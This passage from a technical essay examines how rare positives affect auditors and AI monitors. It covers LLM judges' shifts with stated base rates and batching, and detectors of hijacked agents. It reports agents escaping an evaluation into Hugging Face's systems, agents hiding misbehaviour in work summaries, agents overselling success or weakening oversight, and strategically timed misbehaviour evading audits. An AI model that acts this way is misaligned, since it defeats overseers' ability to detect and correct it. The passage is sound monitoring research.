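Human auditors can also miss positives because they are rare. In the example, the top 500 cases contain seven of the ten daily positives, so an auditor who reads them meets one about every 70 cases. That is close to the 1% rate at which observers in Wolfe and colleagues' study missed 30% of their targets. If auditors missed the same share, they would catch an average of 4.9 positives a day instead of seven.

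The random audits are worse, because only about one unflagged case in 33,000 is positive. If an auditor recognised only 27% of positives, the share of the rarest items that players of the luggage-screening game found, they would need about ten years, rather than three, for a 95% chance of recognising a missed positive.

Alarm fatigue, the tendency to respond to alarms more slowly or stop responding after too many false ones, may add to this. In the example, 98.6% of the flags are false, far more than the operators in Axelsson's sources would have put up with. An auditor with a fixed list can't ignore an alarm as an operator can, but may read the list hastily, as searchers tend to do when targets are rare.

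Auditors could also err in the other direction. Without feedback on their verdicts, they might start to confirm milder and milder cases, as the people judging dots did. The monitor's precision would then look better than it is.

Seeding helps with both problems. The organisation adds known positives to the auditors' list without marking them, then tells the auditors afterwards which ones they missed. Adding 48 to the 500 top-scoring cases raises the share of positives from 1.4% to 10%. Wolfe and colleagues' observers missed 16% of targets at that prevalence. If the total number of audits stayed at 500, the organisation would drop the 48 lowest-scoring of the 500 cases, which contain about one positive every eight days. Auditors with the observers' miss rates would then catch about 5.8 real positives a day, compared with 4.9 without seeding.

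Seeding also shows how often the auditors miss positives. In a week they would judge 336 known positives, enough to estimate a miss rate of 30% to within about five percentage points. Evans and colleagues measured mammographers' misses this way. The feedback on seeded cases probably matters too, given that Epping and colleagues' labellers missed fewer blasts when half their feedback images showed one.

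This gain comes with more false alarms, because an auditor who expects more positives will also mistake more negatives for positives. The seeds must also be hard to tell from real cases, or auditors will learn to spot them. Since someone has to know that a seed is positive, seeding can only measure how well auditors recognise familiar kinds of positive.

### What developers find in real traffic

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own AI agents. Small classifiers called activation probes first screen the model's internal activity. A language model reviews what the probes flag, an investigative agent examines what the reviewer flags, and the most serious cases go to a person. The probes are tuned to accept more false alarms so that they miss fewer cases.

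According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that they don't flag. With q at 5%, a kind of misbehaviour that the probes never detect must occur about 60 times before the reviewer has a 95% chance of having read an instance. That is far fewer than the 3,000 in the earlier example, but still a lot if a single instance can do serious harm. Sampling at this rate is possible only because a language model does the reading. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company sends its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs and all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, straight to the reviewer.

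An audit can find events only in the traffic it samples from. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations. Even a complete audit of monitored traffic would therefore have missed the incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that by November the company was monitoring its frontier models in most deployment settings and in every internal deployment that uses tools.

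OpenAI has since replayed the agents' recorded behaviour to its current monitors, in effect seeding them with a known positive. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment. The reconstruction is OpenAI's own, and no independent validation has been published. It also tests only one incident, which the developers already knew about when they improved the monitors.

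Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports on agents that wrote instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour into the summaries from which they later continued their work. OpenAI detected such instructions in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.27% of those from its successor, GPT-6 Astra. If the monitor's false-alarm rate was the same for both models, it can't have been much above 0.27%, because false alarms can't outnumber detections. In that case, at least about seven eighths of the detections for GPT-5.6 Sol were real. But the figures don't measure recall, and the detection rate could also have fallen because GPT-6 Astra's instructions were harder to recognise.

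Rarer behaviour took longer to find. An unreleased model in the Astra family inserted instructions unrelated to its task into 27 summaries on 18 July, and OpenAI discovered this on 9 August.

The most detailed public count comes from Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, had a language-model judge read 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Zhang refined the judge's instructions by hand, partly to avoid false positives among the cases it called severe. The judge looked for agents that oversold their success and for agents that weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission:

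| Severe cases | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Weakening oversight | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The low rates in Transluce's own sessions show that Zhang's judge raised very few false alarms there. Yang and colleagues measured much higher false-alarm rates, 32% to 41%, for monitors on benign samples matched to misbehaving ones. The comparison somewhat favors Zhang's judge because its rates count only severe cases, but it still suggests that a careful monitor can have a low false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

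The 0.0% is rounded, so it could mean no cases or one. If the judge found none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.08% on the rate at which it would flag such sessions. If it found one, the limit is about 0.13%. If the judge recognises only half the severe cases, the limits on the true rate are twice as high. The gap between the two sets of sessions also shows how much prevalence can vary between users of the same kind of tool, so a rate from one set is a poor guide to another.

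OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that detecting rare failures may take prolonged observation. For failures too rare to appear in routine traffic, the company has auditor agents alter tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. These tests can show that a failure is possible and whether the safeguards catch it, but not how often it occurs, because the auditors choose cases that are likely to produce it.

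### Audits of a possibly hostile model

AI control researchers study how to use a model safely when it might be working against its developers. Trusted reviewers, usually people, can check only part of the model's output. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, warn that AI systems already produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee, so the main constraint is the number of audits reviewers can do.

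The arithmetic is the same as for fraud, but the yield matters even less. If the model behaves well nearly all the time, almost every audit will find nothing, and the budget is there to catch the exception. If recall is 70% at the cut-off the budget allows, auditors miss a single harmful act 30% of the time. If the model commits three such acts and the misses are independent, auditors miss all three only 2.7% of the time, but they miss at least one 66% of the time. The 2.7% matters if one detection is enough to stop the model before it does harm, and the 66% matters if one undetected act is enough to cause a disaster.

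If a model times its misbehavior strategically, the positives do not come from a fixed population, so neither recall measured on past cases nor a long run of clean audits guarantees how it will act next. Even with a fixed population, extra audits bring diminishing returns. In the earlier bell-curve example, 500 audits a day give 70% recall, 1,000 give 78%, and 5,000 give 93%.

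## Whether a language model's verdicts move with rarity

A language model's verdict depends on everything in its prompt, so the same model can judge the same payment differently in different prompts. A classifier that scores one payment at a time receives no information about how rare fraud has become. A language model doing the same job might get that information from a sentence in its instructions about how common fraud is, from the other payments in the same prompt, or from its own earlier verdicts in a long conversation. Any of these could produce a prevalence effect without retraining.

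A developer can close all three routes by giving each case a fresh prompt that states no base rate. The prompt for a given case is then the same however rare positives become. Labelled examples in the instructions imply a base rate, but that rate stays the same until someone changes the examples.

Many developers put several cases in one prompt anyway, so that the model reads the instructions only once per batch. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a study of text annotation in which batches of 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80% and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

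### Being told the base rate

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested how strongly language models react to a stated base rate. Six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judged whether German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. A sentence in the prompt gave the share of AI texts in the study as about 20%, 50% or 80%. The texts stayed the same, so any change in the answers came from that sentence.

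Each model appeared in two versions, the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the version after post-training, which turns it into an assistant. Laubrock read off the probabilities of the answers "AI" and "human" and took the difference of their logarithms, which gives the log-odds of "AI". For an ideal observer, raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moves the log-odds of every text by the change in the prior log-odds:

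$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \ln 16 = 2.77.$$

The models moved by very different amounts:

| | Average shift in log-odds | Share of the ideal shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 2.77 | 100% |
| Six base models | 0.18 to 1.40 | 6% to 51% |
| Five post-trained models | 3.67 to 10.93 | 130% to 390% |
| OLMo 3 Think, post-trained | 1.21 | 44% |

The base models gave the base rate too little weight, and most assistants gave it too much. The criterion shifted more than d′ did. Across 72 comparisons between the 20% and 80% prompts, the criterion moved by 1.19 on average, while d′ moved by only 0.14, in no consistent direction. In 24 of these comparisons the criterion could hardly move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts. In the 14 where neither prompt produced one-sided answers, the criterion moved reliably every time and d′ in three.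 Rarity produces the same pattern in people searching for targets, although the models here only read about it.

The sizes of the assistants' shifts are uncertain. When the sentence stating the rate gave the share of human texts first, the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61. The assistants also gave more extreme log-odds in general, which explains part of their larger shift. Measured in standard deviations of the log-odds among texts of the same kind, the stated rate moved the base models by 0.9 to 3.3 and the assistants by 2.0 to 5.3. Most of the models could barely tell AI texts from human ones when asked directly, and a stated base rate may affect their verdicts less in tasks where the case itself gives clear evidence.

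Laubrock tested no share below 20%, so the effect of telling a monitor that 1% of cases are positive has to be extrapolated. Take a case that a monitor would call positive with a probability of 99% if it believed that half of all cases were. At a prevalence of 1%, the correct probability is 50%. The table shows what the monitor would say if it gave the stated 1% the same relative weight as the models gave the shares of 20% and 80%:

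| Weight given to the stated rate | Probability that the case is positive |
|---|---|
| 6% (weakest base model) | 99% |
| 51% (strongest base model) | 90% |
| 100% (ideal observer) | 50% |
| 130% | 20% |
| 390% (strongest assistant) | under 0.001% |

The relative weight may well be different at 1%. But if it is similar, truthfully telling an assistant that violations are rare could make it miss nearly all of them. Developers who know the base rate can leave it out of the prompt and correct the model's probability afterwards with the log-odds formula for label shift, which gives the base rate its proper weight.

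### Other cases in the same prompt

A stated base rate changes only when someone edits the prompt, but the mix of cases in a batch follows the real prevalence automatically. Suppose that a monitor reads payments in random batches of 25. The company in which it meets a given fraudulent payment depends on how common fraud is:

| Prevalence | Other frauds expected in the batch | Chance that there are none |
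|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | practically zero |
| 10% | 2.4 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.24 | 79% |
| 0.1% | 0.024 | 98% |

In a balanced benchmark, this payment appears alongside a dozen other frauds. In use, at a prevalence of 1% or less, it usually appears alongside 24 honest payments. If the surrounding payments affect the monitor's verdict, recall in the benchmark will differ from recall in use. Most of the change in recall would come as prevalence falls from 50% to about 1%, because by then nearly all the surrounding payments are already honest. Real frauds often arrive in bursts, which would make the change less regular.

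Xie and Alanwar show that a model's verdict on an item depends partly on the other items in the batch. They had five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge 2,000 social-media comments for harm, 2,000 short answers to science questions for correctness, and 2,000 reviews for their star rating. The models judged each item alone and in several random batches of 25. For harm and short answers, moving an item to a new random batch changed 11% to 22% of decisions. Trivial edits, such as renaming the items or rewording the instructions, changed 4% to 8%. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions when items moved to a new batch.

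This barely affected standard performance measures. Batching changed the area under the ROC curve by between −0.033 and +0.010 compared with judging items alone. Some items moved up the ranking and others moved down, so the overall ranking was about as good as before, but a different set of people would have had their comments removed.

To find the source of the changes, Xie and Alanwar reshuffled the batches in different ways. One version kept an item's place and neighbours but reordered the neighbours, another replaced the neighbours, and so on. They then assumed that each item has a hidden score, that the model flags it when the score passes a threshold, and that the company moves the score up or down. On this model, the variation between batches divides as follows:

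| Source of the variation | Share, by model and task | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the neighbours | 42% to 69% | – |
| The item's place in the batch | 9% to 32% | – |
| Which neighbours it has | 1% to 25% | 15% |
| Place and neighbours in combination | −7% to 18% | 7% |

The true shares can't be negative, so the −7% is estimation error. In a later run, the models judged every batch in nine different orders, and the estimated share due to the neighbours' identity was 11% to 22%.

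A change in prevalence would affect a verdict mainly by changing which other comments are in the batch. The models flagged roughly half of the comments, so the share of harmful ones in a random batch of 25 would typically vary by about ten percentage points either side of 50%. Any effect of that variation is already included in the 11% to 22%. But Xie and Alanwar did not deliberately vary prevalence in these batches, and a random batch would almost never contain just one harmful comment.

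Their model also has a consequence for rare flags that they do not draw out. If the company contributes a share D of the variance in scores, and the threshold lies h standard deviations above the average score, two random batches disagree on a share of decisions equal to

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\int_{1-D}^{1}\frac{e^{-h^2/(1+r)}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\,dr.$$

When D is 10%, which is within the range they measured for harm and short answers, and the monitor flags half of all cases, the two batches disagree on 14.4% of decisions. If the monitor flags only 1% of cases, the formula gives 0.92% disagreement, but about 46% of the flagged cases would lose their flag in another batch, compared with 14.4% when half the cases are flagged. This is because rare flags lie in the thin upper tail of the scores, where most cases are close to the threshold. The calculation assumes that all scores follow a single bell curve.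 If real positives score far above everything else, their flags will be much more stable.

Majority voting only partly removes the effects of batching. Voting over nine orderings of each batch left 52% to 60% of the disagreements between batches. A majority vote over fifteen entirely different batches still differed in 8% to 18% of cases from the verdict the model gave when it judged the item alone. Batching must therefore shift many verdicts systematically as well as add noise.

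Judging each case alone removes the problem, and it need not cost much if the provider discounts instructions the model has already processed. Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens, each case takes 200, and repeated instructions cost a tenth of the normal price. A case in its own prompt then costs the same as 300 full-price tokens, compared with 240 for a case in a batch of 25 with no discount.

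### Whether harmless company makes a model stricter

None of the flip rates shows which way a monitor's verdicts shift when nearly all its other cases are harmless. The model might require stronger evidence before it flags a case, as people do when they search for rare targets. Or it might start to flag milder cases, because they stand out among harmless ones.

Batching alone made some models flag fewer comments. Gemma 4 flagged 49% of the comments when it judged them alone and 31% in batches, and Granite went from 59% to 43%. Both models ranked the comments slightly better in batches. GLM-4 flagged 48% either way, and Qwen3-4B flagged slightly more in batches. Matter and colleagues (2024), cited by Xie and Alanwar, found that GPT-4 labelled violent speech less often in larger batches. These results show only that the number of cases in a prompt can move the criterion, because a larger batch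 doesn't make the target rarer.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) varied the share of harmful cases in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They assembled prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens from numbered sentences, some of them toxic, offensive or hateful, and asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to list the harmful ones. The abstract gives a range of 1% to 50% harmful sentences, but the method lists only 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. Sentences averaged about 30 tokens, so the shortest prompts contained around 20 sentences, of which one was harmful at the 5% share and ten at the 50% share. The models judged 128 random prompts in each setting, as well as the same sentences one at a time.

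In the detailed results, which are for Llama 3, recall, precision and F1 all rose with the share of harmful sentences at every prompt length. According to the abstract, however, performance peaked at 25%. In both accounts, the models did worse when harmful sentences were rare. Llama 3's precision would rise with prevalence even if its verdicts on individual sentences stayed the same, but the rise in recall suggests that it missed a larger share of harmful sentences when there were few of them.

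The share of sentences flagged suggests that the model changed its criterion. When Llama 3 judged hate-speech data one sentence at a time, with half the sentences hateful, it caught 92% of the hateful ones but flagged 76% of all sentences, which implies a false-alarm rate of 60%. At those rates, it would flag 62% of the sentences in a prompt where only 5% were hateful. In the long prompts, the share it flagged was much closer to the share that was actually harmful. A model that flags about 5% of the sentences in a prompt where 5% are harmful can't have a false-alarm rate above 5.3%. If it flags half the sentences when half are harmful, and catches 70% of the harmful ones, its false-alarm rate is 30%. The share of harmful sentences it catches and its false-alarm rate would then both fall as harmful sentences become rarer, as they do in human searchers.

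Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a model given many sentences in one prompt can better estimate how many are harmful, but doesn't have enough evidence to tell which ones. That would resemble a person learning the base rate without being told it, though the models received no feedback. Their models are small by current standards, and 5% is a high rate for a monitored event. A model asked for a list may also behave differently from one that must give a verdict on each case.

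Ghorbanpour and Fraser's result matters even for developers who give each case its own prompt, because one case can contain many parts. For example, a monitor may read a 200-step work log in which an AI agent takes one harmful step. That step is rare within its log, even if such logs are common. They also found that recall fell as prompts became longer.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. According to Xie and Alanwar, Chen and colleagues (2024) placed relevant or irrelevant documents before fixed target documents and found contrast effects, in which language models judge a middling document more relevant after irrelevant ones. A monitor with this tendency would flag more borderline cases as real violations became rarer, much as people called more purple dots blue when blue dots became rarer.

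As with people, the direction may depend on the task, since listing harmful sentences resembles searching baggage and rating relevance resembles judging dots. As violations become rarer, a monitor that scores how suspicious a message is from 0 to 10 could start giving milder messages higher scores, while one that lists policy violations could miss more of them. This is a guess from two studies with different tasks and models, but it would be simple to test by asking both questions about the same cases.

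### Earlier verdicts in a conversation

When cases arrive one after another in a single conversation, the model sees its previous verdicts as well as the previous cases. *AMEL* ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"; Temkit, 2026) tested twelve models from five providers in this setting. The models judged whether a piece of code was ready for production, a comment was appropriate, or a meal was healthy. They judged each test item with no earlier turns and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier turns. The answers in those turns were 90% "yes", 90% "no", or evenly split.

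For code and comments, "no" flags a problem, so a monitor of rare violations would have a history of mostly "yes" answers. Temkit built the histories from items that were clearly good or clearly bad, so about 10%, 50% or 90% of the earlier items in a conversation were bad. This is close to a prevalence experiment, though it doesn't separate the effect of the earlier items from that of the earlier verdicts.

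The average effect was small, about five percentage points in the probability of an answer. It was as large after five turns as after fifty. It was about twice as large for items the model had been uncertain about as for items it always answered the same way. A history of mostly "no" moved verdicts about one and a half times as far as a history of mostly "yes". Around 7% of the responses contained no readable verdict, and under the least favourable assumption about them, the effect would shrink by about 85%.

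The direction of the effect is unclear, because the paper contradicts itself. Its prose describes models as drifting towards the answer that prevailed in the history. But it defines the bias score as

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{prevailing answer} \mid \text{history}) - P(\text{prevailing answer} \mid \text{no history}),$$

with "no" as the answer of interest when the history is balanced. A model that follows its history has a positive score on this definition, and the reported average is −0.054. Taken literally, the prevailing answer became less likely. The paper also calls a model "contrarian" when its score is positive, so either the definition or the sign of the results is probably reversed. The difference is crucial for a monitor. After a long run of acceptable comments, a model that follows its history would miss more violations, while one that reacts against its history would raise more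 false alarms. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the study is evidence that verdicts shift, but not of which way.

Xie and Alanwar separated the effect of the earlier verdicts from that of the earlier cases. A model judging a batch writes its verdicts one after another, so it has already written eleven when it reaches the twelfth item. The researchers stopped the model just before its verdict on a target item, altered part of what it had read or written, and recorded how the verdict changed. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of the decisions on harm and short answers. Replacing the neighbours' texts while keeping the verdicts changed about as many, 9% to 26%.

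Two of the other edits are relevant to rare events. Lowering each earlier verdict by one level changed 8% to 54% of decisions, and setting all the earlier verdicts on harm to the lowest level, "safe", changed 25% to 69%. An unbroken run of "safe" verdicts would be normal in a monitor of rare events. But in this experiment the verdicts contradicted the texts, many of which were plainly harmful, and the researchers found that such mismatches themselves disrupt the model's decisions. The figures also count changes in either direction. A model can therefore depend heavily on its earlier verdicts, but a genuine run of harmless cases might have a much smaller effect.

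### Judges that keep to their own standards

Some recent evidence suggests that the verdicts of language models used as judges are hard to change. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on whether user requests were safe. One dataset contained 194 English requests with slang or events from after July 2024, which would not have been in most of the judges' training data. Adding a correct explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 by 0.06 on average, while adding an explanation taken from another request made no notable difference.

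The judges were also slow to adopt a new safety policy that differed from what they had learned in training. Alloula and colleagues conclude that judges tend to keep any firm judgment they already have, and learn from context when they have none. If so, the rarity of violations in a monitor's prompt might not affect its verdicts, just as an irrelevant explanation does not.

But individual verdicts can change while F1 stays stable. Xie and Alanwar found that putting cases in a new batch changed more than a tenth of decisions but hardly affected overall performance. Irrelevant explanations could do the same. An explanatory note is also a different kind of context from 24 other cases awaiting a verdict. Alloula and colleagues varied neither the other cases nor how rare unsafe requests were.

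The other results fit the idea that a judge with weak prior views is easier to sway. Laubrock's models reacted strongly to a stated base rate in a task where they had little usable evidence. Temkit found the largest shifts on items where the models were uncertain. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, deciding whether a review had given at least four stars was an easy task for the models, and a new batch changed only 3% to 4% of their decisions. Rarity may therefore have almost no effect on a monitor that checks for blatant violations but still affect one that must judge borderline cases.

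However, a new batch also changed decisions on items the models had judged with high confidence alone, though less often. On harm and short answers, it changed 6% to 21% of those decisions, compared with 14% to 38% on items where confidence was low. A developer therefore can't safely batch the high-confidence items and have the model judge only the rest individually.

### What a direct test would look like

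A full test would place the same target cases in streams where positives are common, uncommon and rare, and measure both the criterion and d′. None of these experiments does all of this. Laubrock measured the criterion and d′, but changed only the stated rate. Ghorbanpour and Fraser changed the real share of positives, but stopped at 5% and did not separate the criterion from d′.

A suitable experiment could use 400 fixed test cases, half of them positive, with some borderline cases among the negatives. The other cases in the prompt would come from pools in which 50%, 10% or 1% are positive. Since the test cases never change, any difference in recall or in the false-alarm rate must come from the company, the stated rate or chance. The test would need at least five conditions:

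| Condition | What the model reads | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | One test case, no stated rate | The baseline and the numerical noise |
| Stated rate | One test case and a rate of 50%, 10% or 1% | The effect of being told |
| Batch | One test case among 24 others | The effect of other cases and the verdicts on them |
| Conversation | 24 earlier cases and the model's verdicts, then the test case | The effect of judging cases one after another |
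| Conversation with feedback | The same, with the right answer after each verdict | Whether feedback makes models stricter, as it does people |

In the batch condition, the experimenter needs to run only the batches that contain a test case, because batches are independent, rather than the full stream of 20,000 cases needed to include 200 positives at a prevalence of 1%. Running each test case with ten random sets of neighbours takes 4,000 prompts per prevalence. If neighbours changed decisions about as often as in Xie and Alanwar's harm task, choosing them at random would add just under one percentage point of error to a difference in recall between two prevalences. With one set of neighbours per case, the error would be nearly three points, which could hide a moderate effect.

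The test case must be in the same position at every prevalence, because position and order together caused most of the variation between batches. The last position is a good choice, since by then the model has read all the neighbours and written all the other verdicts. When the test case comes first, the model has not yet written any verdicts, so comparing the two positions would help to show how much the earlier verdicts matter.

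If the rare streams contain easier negatives than the balanced one, the model may change its criterion because the cases look different, even if their prevalence has no effect. Drawing all negatives from one pool avoids this. To separate the effect of the texts from that of the verdicts, the experimenter could also edit the earlier verdicts, as Xie and Alanwar did, but use neighbours that really are harmless.

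A prevalence experiment on a language model should keep the model's temperature the same throughout. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, and changing it can shift the criterion, which is how readily the model commits itself. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran 168,000 trials in which three models answered factual questions at seven temperatures, and measured how well the probability a model gave its answer separated right answers from wrong ones. Raising the temperature moved the criterion but also changed this separation.

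Cacioli also found that the evidence for right answers varied more than the evidence for wrong ones, so the two bell curves had different widths. If the same is true of a monitor, the simple formula for d′ will be misleading. Suppose the negative curve is 0.6 times as wide as the positive one. Moving the threshold until the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 1% then raises the calculated d′ by 0.42, even though the model separates positives from negatives as well as before. Experimenters can avoid this problem by recording the model's probability for each case, rather than only its yes or no, and comparing whole ROC curves.

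The balanced condition is essential because models can have an extreme criterion even when targets are common. *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,250 people and three models that read images on the same search task, with a target in half the pictures. The searches that were hard for people were mostly hard for the models too. But when the models looked for a plain yellow shape among up to 255 textured ones, they missed about half the targets in the most crowded pictures and almost never raised a false alarm. If the study had tested only rare targets, those misses would have looked like a prevalence effect. Repeating the task with the same pictures, but with a target in only 1% of them, would allow a direct comparison of how rarity affects people and models.

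Screening scientific papers for systematic reviews may be a more natural test, since usually only a small share of the candidates is relevant. Hida and colleagues (2026) studied class imbalance and batch effects in this task. Xie and Alanwar report that, in that study, 1% to 27% of decisions changed between judging papers one at a time and judging them in batches of 20.

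## Whether error rates stay the same as prevalence falls

The precision formula and the label-shift correction both assume that the recall and false-alarm rate measured on old cases also apply to new ones. If they do, rarity changes only precision, as in the first view, and a developer can calculate the new prevalence from the flag rate, as in the third. If they don't, both calculations can be badly wrong, and the developer has to audit current cases, as in the fourth.

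A monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate can change even if the monitor stays the same and judges each case separately, because both rates depend on the mix of easy and hard cases. Whatever makes positives rarer, such as a security fix or a new group of users, usually affects some kinds of positives more than others.

### When the easy positives disappear first

Suppose a company processes 100,000 payments a month, 1,000 of them fraudulent. Its monitor catches 95% of the 800 easy frauds and 40% of the 200 hard ones, and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The company then blocks the schemes behind the easy frauds, one after another:

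| Easy frauds left | Hard frauds left | Prevalence | Caught | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 1.0% | 840 | 160 | 84% |
| 400 | 200 | 0.6% | 460 | 140 | 77% |
| 20 | 200 | 0.22% | 99 | 121 | 45% |
| 0 | 200 | 0.2% | 80 | 120 | 40% |

Recall falls by more than half, although the monitor would still give any particular payment the same score. The false-alarm rate stays at 0.1%, so d′ also falls, from about 4.1 to 2.8. This decline therefore differs from the effect of a stricter criterion, which would lower both recall and the false-alarm rate.

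Auditors who check every flag confirm 840 frauds in the first month and 80 in the last. If the developer divides the 80 by the old recall of 84%, they will estimate that there were 95 frauds and that the monitor missed 15. In fact there were 200, and it missed 120. Between the first month and the last, the number of frauds caught fell by nine tenths, but the number missed fell by only a quarter.

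This pattern is likely wherever people fix the problems their monitor detects. For example, a developer who trains an AI model against the misbehaviour a monitor flags will mostly remove the kinds that the monitor can detect.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) illustrates how the defect rate can be much higher than the flag rate. It evaluated a language-model judge on agents that carry out transactions in conversation, and the judge recognised only about a fifth of the defect patterns. At that recall, a flag rate of 10% would imply that between 29% and 56% of turns were defective, depending on the assumed false-alarm rate. The range is only illustrative, because the paper measured recall over patterns and the flag rate over turns. In one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing, so the defect rate there could not be estimated by correcting the flag rate.

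### When the negatives change

Some fixes turn positives into negatives that resemble them. Suppose attackers hijack 2% of an AI agent's sessions by planting instructions in the data it reads. The developer then makes the agent more resistant, so 0.1% of sessions contain a successful hijack and 1.9% contain a failed attempt. A monitor catches 90% of hijacks, but it also flags 0.1% of ordinary sessions and 20% of sessions with a failed attempt.

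If all attempts succeeded before the fix, the false-alarm rate was 0.1%, and the formula predicts a precision of 47% at the new prevalence. But after the fix, failed attempts raise the false-alarm rate to 0.48%, so the precision is 16%. A security team may still want to know about failed attempts, but far fewer of its flags will be hijacks than the formula predicted.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki measured how much the mix of negatives affects real detectors. They first audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six did not test detectors on data from a second source.

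They then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent runs. Its negatives include ordinary harmless runs and "hard negatives", which are more difficult to tell from attacks. One detector was a logistic regression that used the names of the tools and features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of steps. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.879, which sounds respectable. With a threshold that flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data, it caught 77% of those in the test data. Its false-alarm rate depended heavily on the negatives:

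| Negatives in the test | False-alarm rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless runs only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| The benchmark's mix, 27% hard | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Even in the middle row, the detector raises about 12 false alerts for every true one. With the benchmark's mix of negatives, lowering the attack rate from 3.2% to 1.0% would reduce precision as much as moving from the first row to the last. The detector also flagged 21.8% of failed attacks, nearly twice its rate for ordinary runs.

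About half the runs in the test were attacks, so Abbasi and colleagues calculated precision for a 2% attack rate from the recall and false-alarm rate they measured. Their study shows how much the false-alarm rate changes with the mix of non-attack runs, but not whether recall or the false-alarm rate changes as attacks become rarer.

### New tools and new settings

The negatives also change when an agent gets new tools. To imitate this, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of some tools in the test data. The logistic regression flagged 19% of negatives when every tool was familiar and 66% when none was. For a small recurrent network that read the sequence of tool calls, the share rose from 4.5% to 74%. The network ranked runs better than the regression when every tool was familiar, but worse once about half the tools were unfamiliar.

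The network's code for "unknown tool" never occurred in its training data, so the network had not learned how to treat unknown tools. When the researchers replaced 20% of the tool names with this code during training, the false-alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7% however many tools were hidden.

That repair doesn't help with every change of setting. Another detector used a pretrained encoder to process the text of each step and had no untrained inputs. The researchers trained it on four of AgentDrift's five domains, such as banking and email, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each domain. On three of the held-out domains, its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6%. On the other two, its recall fell from 80% to 35% and 62%.

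None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift ranked runs better than chance on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of several commercial models. The logistic regression flagged 22.4% of the harmless runs and 22.5% of the hijacked ones, so its flag rate would be almost the same at any prevalence. A text classifier with a nearly perfect score on AgentDrift did no better, probably because it had learned the templates of the synthetic data.

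AlignmentCheck, a published monitor, did rank the runs on both benchmarks well. It asks a language model whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request, and its developers had trained it on neither benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues ran the same prompt on two models:

| Model | Benchmark | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 85% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
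| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88% | 3.8% | 32% |

With Claude, recall was nearly the same on both benchmarks, but the false-alarm rate differed by a factor of eight. The 32% figure is uncertain (interval 20% to 59%) because AgentDojo had only 392 harmless runs. The two benchmarks also differ from each other more than one company's traffic usually changes from month to month. Still, anyone who had tested this monitor only on AgentDojo would not have expected so many false alarms on data like AgentDrift's.

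Resetting the threshold without labels only partly helped, because a new threshold can restore the number of alerts but not the detector's ability to rank runs. The researchers chose new thresholds on 200 unlabelled runs from the unfamiliar domain so that each detector would flag the same share of runs as before. This lowered the regression's average false-alarm rate to between 22% and 31%. But under an assumed attack rate of 2%, the recurrent network then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks.

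### What diagnostic medicine has found

Doctors call recall "sensitivity" and one minus the false-alarm rate "specificity". *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a primer for doctors, teaches that both are stable "for all intents and purposes", though it adds that features of a study or its population can make them vary with prevalence.

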